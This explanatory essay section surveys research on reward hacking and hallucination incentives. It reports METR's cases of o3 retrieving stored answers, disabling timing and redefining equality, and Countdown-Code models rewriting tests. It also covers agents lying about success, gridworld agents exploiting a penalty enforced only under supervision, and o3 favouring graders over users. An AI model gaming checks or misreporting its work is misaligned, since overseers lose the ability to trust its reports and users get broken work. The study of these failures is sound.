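METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, gives examples from OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, and a scoring program compared the routine's output with a correct answer computed earlier. o3's routine searched the running program's memory for the stored answer and returned it without computing anything. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure its running time. On another task, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that every comparison came out true.

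How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one suite of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, which implies a rate above 30%. On one task in the second suite, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher in the second suite partly because the model could see the whole scoring function. The tasks there may also have been harder. Both figures could be too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

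Unlike the boat-racing agent, o3 could often recognise that it was defeating the purpose of its task. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics routine, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably judged its exploits acceptable.

METR tested o3 after training, so the tests did not reward it. Its behaviour in them is evidence of what it had learned earlier, presumably in similar environments, but outsiders cannot inspect that training. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to study this kind of learning openly. In it, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. One file contains the problem and another contains the test, and the model can edit both. It could therefore change the target to 15 and write 3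 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

Training rewards the model when the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original problem, and if it passes the test without solving the problem, they count it as reward hacking. When they trained eight small models directly on this reward, only two learned to hack, while the other six got better at arithmetic.

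They then added a common preparatory step, for which they collected about 16,000 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, in which o4-mini had tampered with the files without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution. The filter kept them because the tampering had let them pass the test.

After imitating these examples, previously honest models still had hacking rates near zero when reinforcement learning began. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then rose to between 80% and 90%, and Qwen2.5-7B finished at 96%. But Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The examples also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas a model that had learned to hack without examples changed the target number.

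The habit carried over to other work. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the researchers counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by an exploit, such as copying the expected outputs into the program:

| Model | Original model | After training on Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

Removing the cheating solutions before the imitation step worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of problems without cheating, the highest share under any repair. A penalty during reinforcement learning also helped, and the largest one cut the hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Both repairs require knowing which solutions passed by cheating, which is easy in an arithmetic game, but most real software projects lack that information. Khalifa and colleagues also acknowledge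 that the models were small and the cheating crude.

Larger systems have continued to exploit tests. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in about 80% of runs on an early version of one set of tasks. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its main software suite. The behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and judged that nearly 2% contained severe cases, in which an agent lied about its success or weakened the checks on its work.

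### Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to scoring rules, most of which do not reflect that a wrong answer is usually worse than no answer.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of its best guess will average 0.2 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. Without that penalty, guessing scores better on average than abstaining at any confidence above zero. A review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

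Kalai and colleagues argue that language models begin to make factual errors in pretraining, before their answers are scored. A model learns the rules of spelling from millions of examples, but one stranger's birthday doesn't help it predict another's. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

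The proof turns the text generator into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the generator gives it a high enough probability. The generator's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. When no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier must often make errors, so the generator must often make them too.

Post-training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, and it does reduce hallucination. But a developer that compares models by accuracy has a reason to prefer one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

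The researchers propose that tests penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one at 70% has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

They tried this on four models with a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives the average score without and with the safeguard:

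| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | One-point penalty, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | One-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

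The first two columns score the same responses, so their difference is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%, but accuracy reflects only the drop in correct answers. When each wrong answer loses one point, every model scores higher with the safeguard, whether or not the question states the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

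When the rule was stated, abstaining could earn no points, so the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in the column for accuracy with the rule stated therefore don't show that abstaining has stopped lowering accuracy.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that language models hallucinate because of their architecture. On this view, a model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for a claim, so no scoring rule can teach it when to abstain. The results for GPT-5 count against the strong form of this objection, because comparing two of its own answers caught most of its errors. But the models were poorly calibrated. When told that an error would lose them 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without this safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

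Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive to guess, but do not separate them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) aims to do so, as a complement to their argument. It compares questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model's ability is about the same for both kinds of question, but an honest answer looks different.

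*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts much of the diagnosis but points out that new scoring rules directly affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Kalai and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers also use scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) more directly builds abstention into the reward, with the acceptable level of risk as an input.

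Any penalty for wrong answers is still a simplification. Kalai and colleagues observe that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift, and that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

### When nobody states the goal

Capable models can sometimes infer what a reward leaves out. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small board games from 2017. Each relevant game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants. The researchers told the models the available moves but not the game's purpose.

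One game is a boat race. The observed reward gives points for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, and the hidden reward measures progress around the track. Each model played 100 games:

| Model | Told to complete laps? | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | no | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | no | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | yes | 6.8 | 22.0 |
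| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | no | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred from the layout that it should go round the track, and did so almost perfectly. It did much better than its sister model, even when the sister model was told the goal. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow, and continued after noting that it was oscillating. The researchers call this an exploit, but it earned less observed reward than going round the track, so it was partly bad play.

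The results of further training are clearer. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In the boat race, the two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. None of the four had shown this kind of gap before the training. Full laps earned an observed reward of 24, so the observed reward favoured racing only slightly. The researchers emphasise that the models never tried a full lap in training, because they found the back-and-forth trick immediately.

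In another game, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The larger model did better on both measures, but the gap between them was about 15 points in both cases. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the use of the shortcut but did not prevent it.

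A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden reward of the four models tested without training. Its written reasoning showed that it had misidentified the interruption square as an object to collect and moved onto it for that reason.

### Written guidelines and rubrics

If models understand language, a developer can write down how they should behave instead of hoping that ratings convey it. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a long public document that already discouraged flattery when the company released the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

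The Model Spec correctly described what OpenAI wanted, but a rule affects training only if something scores compliance with it. OpenAI used agreement with the Spec as one of its reward signals, but other signals competed with it, and no release test measured flattery. The Spec was still useful because it gave staff a standard for judging the flattery a failure. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would let behavioural problems block a launch.

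Instructions at the moment of use have a mixed record. In the boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward by 31 points. Stating the penalty for errors improved all four models' scores on SimpleQA. But METR tried adding instructions to a task that o3 tended to cheat on, with 20 runs for each version:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
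| use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| do not cheat | 80% |
| do not reward hack | 70% |
| the work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

80% and 70% differ by only two runs, so none of these instructions clearly helped. An instruction seems to work when it gives the model information it lacks, such as the purpose of a game or how serious an error would be. It does much less when the model already recognises its plan as unwelcome, as o3 apparently did on several tasks.

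Prohibiting hacking during training can also reduce honest solutions. Khalifa and colleagues used a stricter and a milder wording to tell Qwen2.5-7B not to modify the tests while it trained on Countdown-Code. Hacking fell below 20%, but the stricter wording also reduced honest solutions to zero, while the milder wording left them near 40%.

Anthropic has had some success with the opposite instruction, known as inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, then remove the instruction afterwards. A model that cheats under these conditions is following instructions, so it may not learn to defy them. Rogero reports that this reduced the wider misbehaviour that follows from learning to hack, but that the method has gaps and researchers have a poor understanding of why it works. In Countdown-Code, it nearly eliminated hacking once the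 instruction was removed, though honest performance only partly recovered.

A graded rubric, which awards points for several qualities instead of a single pass or fail, can express more of what a designer wants, but it can also make omissions harder to notice. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined that gave partial credit for "I don't know", has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10. The rubric's wording suggests that an honest "I don't know" may score below a "fair" response containing a falsehood, so it may still reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as a right-or-wrong test does.

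Training can also teach a model to favour the grader when the grader conflicts with a written instruction. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, gave versions of o3 invented beliefs about what the grader wanted and what the user or developer wanted. They made the two conflict because, as the OpenAI post on the method explains, a model that starts writing code in the grader's favourite style might merely be assuming that the user likes it too. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. A developer would try to avoid such a conflict. If the grader enforced the developer's guidelines accurately, the same tendency would make the model follow them, but the grader would have to recognise every breach that matters.
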